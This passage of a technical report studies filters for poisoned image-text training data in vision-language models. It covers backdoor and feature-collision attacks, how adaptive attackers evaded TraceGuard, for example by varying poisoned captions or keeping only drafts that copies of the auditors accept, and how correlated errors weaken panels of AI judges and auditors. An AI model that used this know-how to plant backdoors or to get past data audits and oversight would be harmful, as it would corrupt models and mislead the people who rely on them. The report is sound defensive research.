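| MP-Nav | 100% (4.5%) | 0% (5.0%) | 0% (11.3%) | 100% (53.3%) | 0% (9.7%) |
| BadCLIP++ | 100% (4.7%) | 100% (4.7%) | 1% (5.0%) | 61.7% (4.8%) | 10.3% (10.0%) |
| C² Attack | 99.6% (4.0%) | 0% (10.9%) | 99.6% (4.0%) | 20% (20.0%) | 0% (11.1%) |
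| TrojVLM | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Mean of all 19 attacks | 98.4% (5.4%) | 67.4% (5.3%) | 72.4% (6.4%) | 63.3% (12.7%) | 28.1% (9.1%) |

TraceGuard's headline mean recall of 98.4% (bottom row) was measured with one encoder, ViT-B/32, and every replacement lowered the mean by at least 26 points. The fixed thresholds may suit ViT-B/32 better than the other encoders, in which case adjusting them could recover some of the loss. But a developer would need examples of known poisons to adjust them, and would have none for an unknown attack.

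The filter reached 100% detection for OpenCLIP on both Shadowcast and MP-Nav, but only by discarding about half of each dataset. Removing the same amount at random would have caught about half of the poisons.

Many of the results are close to all or nothing, and which encoder does better can depend on the attack. TraceGuard found all of the BadCLIP++ poisons and none of the C² Attack poisons with RN50, and nearly the reverse with ViT-B/16. Its selection procedure probably amplifies small differences between encoders. A slight change in the features can lead it to choose a different set of pairs, which makes recall jump instead of changing gradually. The 3% recall on Shadowcast with ViT-B/16 therefore doesn't prove that the encoder lost the evidence of the attack.

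Each swap also replaced the text encoder, because TraceGuard needs a matching pair of encoders. The test therefore shows how much the filter depends on the pair, but not how much of the difference is due to the vision encoder. For TrojVLM, the text alone may have been enough to find the poisoned pairs. If a chosen response recurs in those pairs, the search for rare phrases can find them whichever vision encoder the filter uses.

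### Relatedness to the target's encoder

If shared perception determined whether a filter detects an attack, detection rates should vary with how closely the filter's encoder is related to the target's. Li and colleagues list the training data for each attack but not the target's encoder, so this can be checked only for attacks whose original papers give enough detail.

Li and colleagues say they followed the original attack settings, so their Shadowcast target was probably LLaVA-1.5, which uses a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 as its vision encoder. None of the five filter encoders shares that encoder's weights.

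The degree of relatedness does not predict the Shadowcast results either. The three OpenAI CLIP encoders, which are the target encoder's closest relatives, had recall of 100%, 2% and 3%. SigLIP is more distantly related, but it caught every poison with a false-positive rate of only 7.4%. The MP-Nav results make a simple rule linking relatedness to recall even less likely. SigLIP's recall there was 0%, although MP-Nav used the same clean data as Shadowcast and, if it also used the same target encoder, SigLIP was equally related to the target in both tests.

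The results for Text-Guided Backdoor fit the idea better. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, which uses an ordinary word as the trigger. For example, a search model returns the attacker's picture whenever a query contains "flower". The attack's default target uses CLIP RN50x4, a larger relative of RN50. TraceGuard detected all of these poisons with each of OpenAI's three encoders, but only 16.9% with OpenCLIP and 4.7% with SigLIP.

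One would expect this difference if related encoders expose the same poisons. But the trigger is a word, so the text encoders may be causing the difference. Fine-tuning also changes the target's text encoder, so even a filter that started with the same weights would not exactly match the fine-tuned target.

The results for one attack support the idea and those for another contradict it, which is too little evidence for a general rule. The study also contains no confirmed case of a filter that shares the target's vision encoder. It therefore doesn't show whether sharing an encoder helps or hurts, or whether choosing a more distant one is enough.

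### A filter whose encoder learns from the suspect data

Detect-CLIP comes closer to encoding the data as the target model does. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) first train a CLIP model on the suspect dataset and then examine its encodings. If the data contain a backdoor, the filter's encoder learns it too.

The method assumes that poisoned images are rare and end up far from ordinary ones. It takes a random batch of images and measures how far each one is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour. One version divides this distance by the neighbours' own distances, so an image in a sparse region scores high only if its neighbours lie in denser regions. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 images usually contains at most one poisoned image, so a poisoned image's neighbours are clean and far away.

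The researchers measured detection by the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. With an RN50 encoder, this probability was above 98% for nine of ten attacks and 97.1% for the tenth, a clean-label attack. With ViT-B/16, it was 71.5% for the same clean-label attack.

This difference may also depend on how well the attack worked. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 95% of tests on the RN50 model and 19% on the ViT-B/16 model. A backdoor that the model barely learned may leave little trace. But success rate does not fully explain how easy a poison is to detect. On ViT-B/16, one attack with a 12.2% success rate was easier to detect than another with a 95.8% success rate.

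Huang and colleagues suggest that developers clean the data with RN50 and then train any encoder they like on the rest, which would separate the filter's encoder from the target's. In their main test of the defence, though, the filter and the target both used RN50. Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%.

Li and colleagues found much worse performance. Detect-CLIP caught 4.8% of the poisons in a standard backdoor attack with a visible patch and removed 5.0% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. It removed nothing in three other attacks.

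Dataset size may be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from CC3M for the patch attack, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on about 2.3 million. An encoder trained on only 100,000 pairs might not separate poisons as clearly. The studies also measured different things, and a method can rank pairs well but still remove the wrong number of them.

### Shared perception or judging pairs one at a time

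Filters miss some poisons, possibly because they represent the image in the same misleading way as the target model. They might instead represent the image well enough but examine image-text pairs one at a time, and each pair looks plausible by itself.

With CLIP ViT-B/32, a similarity filter caught none of the Shadowcast or MP-Nav poisons, while TraceGuard caught all of them. The encodings therefore contained enough information to find the poisons, but finding them required comparing across pairs.

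In Text-Guided Backdoor, Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence with a different encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16. The image-text distances of clean and poisoned pairs overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them. TraceGuard found all the poisons with an encoder of the same type, but the two tests used different datasets, so this comparison is less direct.

Ordinary data can create the same problem without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in CC3M, about 0.03% of the dataset, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. A pattern they reconstructed from a CLIP model trained on CC3M made the model label 92.4% of test images as this cake. An auditor that checks each caption against its picture has no basis for rejecting any of the 798 pairs, because the harm comes from the repetition.

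This evidence does not rule out shared perception as a cause of other misses, because the 19 attacks were not designed to test details that an encoder fails to record. The Shadowcast results also do not show how an auditor with the target's own encoder would have performed.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the encoder and the method independently. Researchers could run a pair-by-pair auditor and a neighbour-based filter on the same Shadowcast data, testing each with LLaVA-1.5's ViT-L/14 and with an unrelated encoder. If the pair-by-pair auditor succeeded only with ViT-L/14, this would confirm that sharing exposes feature collisions. If it failed with both encoders, the auditor's questions or the incomplete collision would be more likely causes.

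### What the rates mean for a large dataset

Suppose a developer has 665,000 pairs, of which 665 are poisoned, and VDC performs at its mean rates. It catches 0.469 × 665 ≈ 312 poisoned pairs and misses 353. It also removes 0.2304 × 664,335 ≈ 153,000 clean pairs.

Filtering removes almost a quarter of the data but leaves more than half of the poisons in the training set. Only about one in 490 removed pairs is a poison, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering, so a person reviewing the removed pairs to recover the clean ones would have to look at hundreds of pairs for each poison.

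Even at TraceGuard's mean rates, the filter would remove 35,700 clean pairs along with about 655 poisons, so only one in 56 removed pairs would be a poison. The ten poisons it would miss could still matter. In a control experiment with ToxicTextCLIP, Li and colleagues removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had detected, which were over 90% of the total, and the attack still succeeded in 79.0% of tests. When they removed all of the poisons, the success rate fell to 1.6%.

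TraceGuard's mean rates may also not hold when poisons are this rare. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for several attacks. TraceGuard removed 10% of each dataset but missed every BadCLIP++ poison at all four tested rates between 0% and 5%. Surprisingly, it had caught every BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where the removal figures imply a poisoning rate of only about 0.3%. The researchers drew new samples of clean and poisoned pairs for the later test, so the result may depend on which pairs surround the poisons.

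Tests with several attacks in one dataset support the same conclusion. When a dataset contained poisons from both BadCLIP++ and the patch attack, TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.7% of the patch poisons. When the dataset also contained poisons from two more attacks, it caught at least 90% of the patch poisons but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons.

### False alarms and adaptive attackers

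A filter should remove almost nothing from a dataset without poisons. TraceGuard removed 5% of a clean sample from CC3M, and 10% and 5% of two clean samples from COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. It removed 20% of a clean dataset that mixed several sources in equal parts.

TraceGuard removed 41.4% of the CC3M pairs in the mixture but only 5.7% of those from one part of COCO. A developer who combines sources could therefore lose much of one source merely because it differs from the others. The amount TraceGuard removes is weak evidence of whether an attack took place, since it removed 5% of the data in the main BadCLIP++ test as well.

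Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. Some attempts to evade it also weakened the attack. When the attacker altered the BadCLIP++ images to suit the filter's encoder and varied the texts among four phrasings, recall fell from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate without a filter also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%.

Text-Guided Backdoor was easier to hide. By alternating between two phrasings in the poisoned texts, the attacker reduced the filter's recall from 100% to 12.7% without changing any images or using the filter's vision encoder. Without a filter, this version succeeded in 33.9% of tests on average, compared with 26.5% for the original. After filtering, it succeeded in 16.5%, compared with 1.6% for the original. These averages come from three training runs with widely varying results, but the drop in recall is large.

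## How much independent evidence a second auditor or a panel adds

A developer who does not trust a single auditor can run a second one on the same pairs. The second auditor is useful to the extent that it catches poisoned pairs the first one misses. Recall alone does not determine how many poisoned pairs the two catch together, because two auditors with the same recall may miss entirely different pairs or exactly the same ones.

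### Joint misses

Two auditors are *independent* here if one missing a poisoned pair does not change the probability that the other misses it. Agreement on clean pairs is not evidence of independence, because two good auditors are both right about nearly all clean pairs whether or not they miss the same poisons.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of poisoned pairs that the two auditors accept. The share that both accept, the joint-miss rate, is

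$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the joint-miss rate expected if the auditors' misses were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which equals the error correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. At any correlation, the joint-miss rate cannot exceed $\min(p_1, p_2)$, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better auditor.

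If two auditors each miss 20% of poisoned pairs, they both miss $0.04 + 0.16\rho$ of the pairs, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. This is 4% if the auditors are independent, 12% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 20% at $\rho = 1$. Out of 1,000 poisoned pairs, the first auditor misses 200, and the second catches 160, 80 or none of those, respectively.

The share of poisons that get past both auditors also has a lower limit, which is $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ when $p_1 + p_2$ is greater than 1. In the encoder-swap test, TraceGuard missed 98% of the Shadowcast poisons with CLIP RN50 and 97% with ViT-B/16, so running both versions would still have let through at least 95%.

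When two auditors have different error rates, their errors can overlap completely even if the correlation is only moderate. If one auditor misses 20% and the other 5%, $\rho$ cannot exceed 0.46, and at that value the first auditor catches nothing that the second misses.

Two auditors' misses can also be correlated when they share no components. Suppose both auditors catch every poison of an easy kind, and each independently misses 40% of a hard kind. If half of the poisons are hard, each auditor misses 20% overall, but both miss the same poison $0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 8\%$ of the time, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall. A developer should therefore measure joint misses separately for each kind of attack.

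### Rejecting on one flag or by majority

The simplest way to use two auditors is to reject a pair if either one flags it. The only poisoned pairs left are then those that both auditors miss, but every clean pair that either one wrongly flags is also removed. If each wrongly flags 5% of the clean pairs, together they remove between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. In a dataset with 99,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned pairs, a second, independent auditor would remove 160 more poisoned pairs and about 4,700 more clean ones.

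Majority voting among three auditors instead lowers the rate of false alarms. The table compares the rules for auditors that each miss 20% of poisons and wrongly flag 5% of clean pairs. The values for $\rho = 0.5$ are calculated for auditors that always agree on half of the pairs and judge the other half independently.

| Rule | Poisons missed, independent | Poisons missed, ρ = 0.5 | Clean pairs removed, independent | Clean pairs removed, ρ = 0.5 |
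|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One auditor | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Two auditors, one flag is enough | 4% | 12% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Three auditors, one flag is enough | 0.8% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| Three auditors, two flags needed | 10.4% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

At $\rho = 0.5$, a third auditor adds little under the one-flag rule, where any auditor can reject a sample. A majority vote of the three keeps far more clean data than two auditors under the one-flag rule, but it misses more poisons.

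Majority voting works especially badly when only one auditor has the relevant evidence. If one auditor in a panel of three uses the target's encoder and the other two use unrelated encoders, only the first should find the mismatch in a Shadowcast pair. The other two would outvote it, so the panel would do worse than that auditor alone.

### An early test of assumed independence

Software engineers faced the same problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a voter accepts the majority's output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

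Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

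Many joint failures involved programs from both universities. More than one student, for example, checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. The students worked separately, but many of them found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined only one aspect of the method, statistical independence. Programs with correlated failures may still be more reliable together than alone.

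Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found this when they repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests failed together on 429 of one million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. When the researchers took majority votes in every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

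Voting mostly removed failures unique to one program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. The group failures remained largely because many agents had made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so choosing one of those would have been better than voting among an average group of three.

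### Correlated errors in language models

The largest studies of shared model errors cover language models that judge text or answer questions. They test whether models from different developers make different mistakes, but their figures do not transfer directly to auditors that inspect images.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

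These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail. An auditor can miss a poison in only one way, by accepting it, so the percentages are not values of $\rho$.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. All nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. An auditor may likewise be lenient towards training text written by a similar model, which would matter for datasets with machine-written responses.

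For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated correlation into an effective number of independent votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ their mean error correlation. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a mean correlation of 0.391, they were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

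All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On another dataset, the majority vote scored 77.7%, below the best judge's 84.2%.

Some of this correlation may come from the reference answers. They were majority verdicts of 100 people, who often disagreed, so several judges could give the same defensible answer and all count as wrong. Similarly, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that for numerical scores, random error in the reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

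*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It estimates that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous. Judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training seed still shared some errors.

A correlated panel can still clean data. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used one to check 12,726 machine-generated labels for product descriptions, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models, each run with three prompts, cast 21 votes per label. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.36, which made the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Three different models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

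Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel found 95.2% of the bad labels, but their counts suggest that it caught only about 78% of the bad ones among the original labels. The panel contradicted 1,416 original labels, and experts found that 946 of those were wrong. The researchers accepted the other 11,310 and had a person check only 400 of them. That check implies that the panel missed roughly 270 wrong labels, about 2.4% of those accepted.

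None of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the check was wrong. Unanimity was much more reliable here than in Kohli's test, probably because a product listing usually settles whether a label is correct. The label errors were also accidental rather than designed to get past the panel.

### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

The closest analogue to the joint-miss rate is *false agreement*, the share of false claims that two language models both accept. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured it in 15 open models from five families, using five sets of claims. The study used the models' own answers as well as *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

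With one type of probe, the mean error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the mean error correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The gain was so small because correlation affects only the formula's second term, which made up about half of false agreement, and because a model from another family may have a higher error rate. Individual pairs also varied far more than the family averages, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more from testing the actual pair of auditors than from checking that they come from different companies.

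Better accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' own answers with the first type of probe, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The independent term $p_1p_2$ fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The same trade-off applies to auditors. The table assumes a first auditor that misses 20% of the poisons and compares four possible partners.

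| Second auditor | Its miss rate | ρ | Joint-miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar to the first | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| More diverse | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| More accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| More diverse but less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |

Accuracy should be measured as recall on the poisons in question, and a general vision benchmark is a poor substitute. For example, a weak auditor that shares the target model's encoder could catch more Shadowcast poisons than a strong auditor with an unrelated encoder.

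### Studies of vision-language models

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) is a similar study of 17 vision-language models from eight families. On about 20,000 questions about photographs, the mean error correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. The 17 models were worth about 2.9 independent voters. A vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7%, only slightly above the best single model's 86.3%.

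Models from different families were therefore only slightly less alike. If two auditors each miss 20%, correlations of 0.67 and 0.53 would give joint-miss rates of 14.7% and 12.5%. These rates are only illustrative, because Bugaud measured errors on ordinary questions. Ambiguous questions could also make several models appear wrong together, as in Kohli's study.

On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right and the vote was wrong. Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family, so their shared mistakes weighed heavily in the vote. Giving each family one vote corrected the result on about a quarter of these questions but slightly lowered accuracy on easier ones. On another 1.1% of the questions, all 17 models were wrong, so no voting rule could have helped.

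Results differ between benchmarks. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, error correlations were low between models with different architectures and high between models with the same architecture. These questions require subject knowledge as well as vision, so the low correlations may partly reflect differences in what the language models know.

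Neither study isolates the vision encoder. Models from different families usually also differ in language model and training data, and any of these differences could explain why their errors are less correlated. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* includes models with known encoders, but it measures how strongly blurring the relevant part of an image affects their answers, rather than shared errors. When each model's questions were ranked by this effect, the rankings had a mean correlation of 0.51 within families and 0.37 across them. On one benchmark, the correlation between LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, and Qwen3-VL, which uses its own encoder, was still 0.45.

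Models that ignore the same part of an image do not always make the same error, since one may guess correctly. The result still fits the finding by Veikherman and colleagues that most errors on simple visual questions arise after the encoder. A controlled test would attach several encoders to the same language model, train each combination on the same data and compare their misses on poisoned pairs, but none of the studies above did this.

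### The attacker chooses the cases

All of these correlations are averages over cases that nobody selected to defeat the judges. An attacker can choose cases that do.

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of an attacker's draft poisons, and their misses are independent. The attacker runs copies of both auditors on the drafts and submits only those that both accept. Both auditors then miss every submitted poison, even though the correlation between their misses, $\rho$, was zero among the drafts. Independence only increases the average number of drafts the attacker must try for each one that passes, from 5 against one auditor to 25 against two. With $\rho = 0.5$, the average against two auditors is about 8.

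An attacker who can generate and test drafts automatically can make 25 attempts with very little effort. But the search requires knowledge of the auditors, and the selected pairs must still work as poisons. Keeping one auditor secret makes the search harder, although transfer between encoders may partly make up for the missing knowledge.

Afrin and Shihab analysed this kind of selection for numerical scores. In their model, someone generates $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score from $J$ judges. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average has variance

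$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

As the panel grows, the variance of its average error approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, so the shared part of the error remains however many judges there are. The upper bound on how far the selected candidate's score can exceed its true quality grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises this bound by a factor of about 1.7.

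An attack can also make misses less correlated than they are on ordinary data. For example, two auditors can reach opposite verdicts on a Shadowcast pair if only one uses the target's encoder. A correlation measured on accidental errors is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the correlation under attack.

Tests on known poisons are more informative, but they need many examples. If two auditors never miss the same pair among 300 poisoned pairs, their true joint-miss rate for that kind of attack could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli describe a more extreme version of this problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently.

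### Errors that the auditors' scores cannot reveal

A developer might hope to detect shared errors by studying how the auditors' scores vary. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores alone are not enough. Ignoring constant differences between judges, the score of judge $j$ is

$$s_j = q + e_j,$$

where $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ the judge's error. For any amount $h$, the scores would be exactly the same if the true quality were $q+h$ and every error were $e_j-h$.

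Suppose three auditors all give an image-text pair a score of 0.9. The correct score may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2, with all three overrating the pair by 0.7. Comparing their scores can reveal errors that differ between auditors, but not an error they all share. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a human check or poisons that the developer planted, or an additional assumption.

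Logic can supply such an assumption. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is false. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false agreements in their text answers, depending on the dataset.

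An auditor could use the same method on captions. If the caption says "a dog facing right", the auditor would also judge "a dog facing left", and if it accepts both for the same photograph, its verdict on direction can't be trusted. This check would probably not expose a feature collision, because an auditor misled into recognising Trump could consistently answer "yes" to Trump and "no" to Biden.

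### Using disagreement between encoders as a warning

In addition to the usual comparison of text and image, a developer can compare image descriptions from two auditors, one that uses the target's encoder and one that uses an unrelated encoder. Each auditor describes the image without seeing its text, so the text cannot influence the description. A language model then flags contradictions about the main subject, such as two different people, and ignores details that only one description mentions.

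The test relies on the same principle as pairing ordinary CLIP with the robust encoder FARE. It should detect an alteration that changes the first auditor's description but not the second's, regardless of the text.

When the text in a Shadowcast pair is specific, a second encoder may not be necessary, because an auditor that shares the target's encoder can already find the mismatch with the text. A second description helps more when the text is vague, as in the video-game task, because two descriptions that name different activities would still conflict.

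If the alteration carries over fully to the second encoder, both auditors describe the attacker's chosen content and the test finds nothing. Only the usual comparison with the text can then expose the image-text pair, and only if the pair is a clean-label poison.

An incomplete collision is more of a concern because the first auditor may still describe Biden, in which case the two auditors' descriptions agree with each other and with the text. More specific questions might help, such as asking each auditor how likely several names are, since a partial shift could change the probabilities without changing the answer.

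The test generally misses poisons that do not depend on an altered image. ImgTrojan uses ordinary pictures, so the descriptions should agree, and only the text reveals the attack. Both descriptions may omit small added logos. The test is also applied to one image at a time, so it cannot find poisons that Li and colleagues could detect only by comparing many pairs.

A blind spot in the target's encoder, which the first auditor shares, by contrast causes disagreement on clean and poisoned pairs alike. If the first auditor has to guess which way a dog faces, it will contradict a correct second auditor about half the time. Frequent disagreement on one type of question therefore points to a weakness of the target and gives little information about any single pair.

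Flagging the pairs on which two auditors disagree could produce many false alarms. Suppose each auditor misidentifies the main subject in 5% of clean images, independently of the other. Exactly one of them would be wrong on 9.5% of the images. With 99,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned pairs, a test that caught 800 poisoned pairs would also flag about 9,400 clean ones, so roughly one flagged pair in 13 would be poisoned. If the auditors' errors on clean images had a correlation of 0.5, false alarms would fall by half. An ideal pair of auditors would therefore make the same mistakes on clean images but react differently to altered ones.

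The closest experiment is *MirrorCheck* (2024), which detects altered images given to a trained vision-language model. The model describes the image, an image generator makes a new picture from the description, and an encoder compares the two pictures. If an altered photograph of Biden led the model to describe Trump, the new picture would show Trump, and an encoder unaffected by the alteration should rate the two pictures as dissimilar. An encoder that the attacker used to make the alteration might still rate them as similar, so *MirrorCheck* averages the similarity over several encoders.

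*MirrorCheck* addresses attacks on a model in use, and its evidence does not cover poisoned training pairs. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on vision-language models and lists consistency checks with several encoders only as a possible future defence. The claim that the disagreement test would catch Shadowcast is therefore an inference from how the attack works. An experiment could test it directly by giving the two auditors both Shadowcast images and the unaltered originals. The originals would show how often the auditors' descriptions conflict when nobody has changed the picture.

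## Checks that do not use a neural encoder

One alteration can mislead several neural encoders at once, even if the encoders are different. File hashes and phrase counts don't encode the image, so they can't have the same blind spots as an encoder. This removes one shared cause of failure, but a check must still detect the poison to be useful.

### Checks that only appear independent

A check is independent of an encoder if replacing the encoder could not change the check's result. Compressing an image takes only ordinary arithmetic, but a check that compares a model's descriptions of the image before and after compression relies on that model for both descriptions.

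Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, built a detector of this type. It encodes an image and a blurred copy with CLIP, and flags the image if the two encodings have a cosine similarity below 0.85. In tests on alterations of size 1, an altered image had a more than 95% chance of looking more suspicious than a clean one on all 15 datasets.

Random noise of size 4 barely affected the similarity, although it changed the pixels more. The detector therefore depends on how CLIP reacts to an alteration, and its signal would probably be much weaker with an unrelated encoder that the alteration hardly affects. A developer could usefully run this test on the target's encoder, but the check would then rely on the same encoder as the target. An attacker could also design alterations that survive the blur. Xu and colleagues did something similar for JPEG by simulating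 the compression while making some of their Shadowcast images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how well an image matches a set of general text prompts and how stable the matches are under slight changes to the image. They then pass the resulting profile to a small classifier. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) also compares images with fixed prompts and needs no access to the attacked model. Both methods still get their measurements from CLIP-type encoders.

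### Exact hashes

An exact hash is a short code computed from all the bytes of a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single bit produces a completely different code. To check files this way, a developer needs a list of codes that someone trustworthy recorded before the attack.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack that this check can stop. Many image-text datasets contain only captions and web addresses, so each developer downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration expires, an attacker can buy the domain and put different images at the old addresses. Controlling at least 0.01% of each dataset in the study cost less than $60 a year.

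The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose images whose captions are useful. The researchers simulated this on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pairs. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and a CLIP model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases.

An attacker could use the same route for a feature collision, looking for captions about Joe Biden and replacing their photographs with altered photographs of him. Neither a person nor an auditor with an unrelated encoder would find anything wrong, but every altered file would fail the hash check.

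Hash checks also reject many harmless images. Researchers who had the original CC3M files from 2018 downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites had re-encoded, resized or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million.

The check would therefore discard about 62% of the available images. If 290 of the 2.9 million images were poisoned, it would remove all of them, along with about 6,200 harmless images for each poisoned one. When the researchers searched CC3M for real attacks, they found three suspicious domains. One belonged to a domain trader and returned advertisements, and the other two had only re-encoded their images.

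A hash also has to cover the right data, and someone has to check it. One LAION release had hashes of the image URLs and captions but not of the images. Two face datasets had image hashes, but nearly all unofficial download programs did not check them. After researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, published SHA-256 hashes of the images.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. If the file was already poisoned by then, it will still pass the check.

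### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance records. These records can list an image's origin, its edits and any use of AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A digital signature ties the record to the file, so software can detect later changes.

If a camera signs a photograph of Biden and an attacker then alters the pixels, the signature no longer matches the image, whichever encoder the alteration was meant to mislead. But the attacker can delete the signature. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads also remove it, so a missing signature is normal. A developer who rejected every unsigned image would lose most of a typical web dataset.

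The attacker can also sign the altered picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that a valid record does not prove that the content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says that the standard's file check skips some parts of the file, so changes there can go undetected.

A trusted camera can also sign a picture it did not take, even when the cryptography works as designed. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, copied a file from another camera onto the memory card of a Nikon Z6 III and used the Nikon's multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black image. The Nikon signed the result as authentic, according to Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon suspended its authentication service and decided to revoke every certificate it had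 issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

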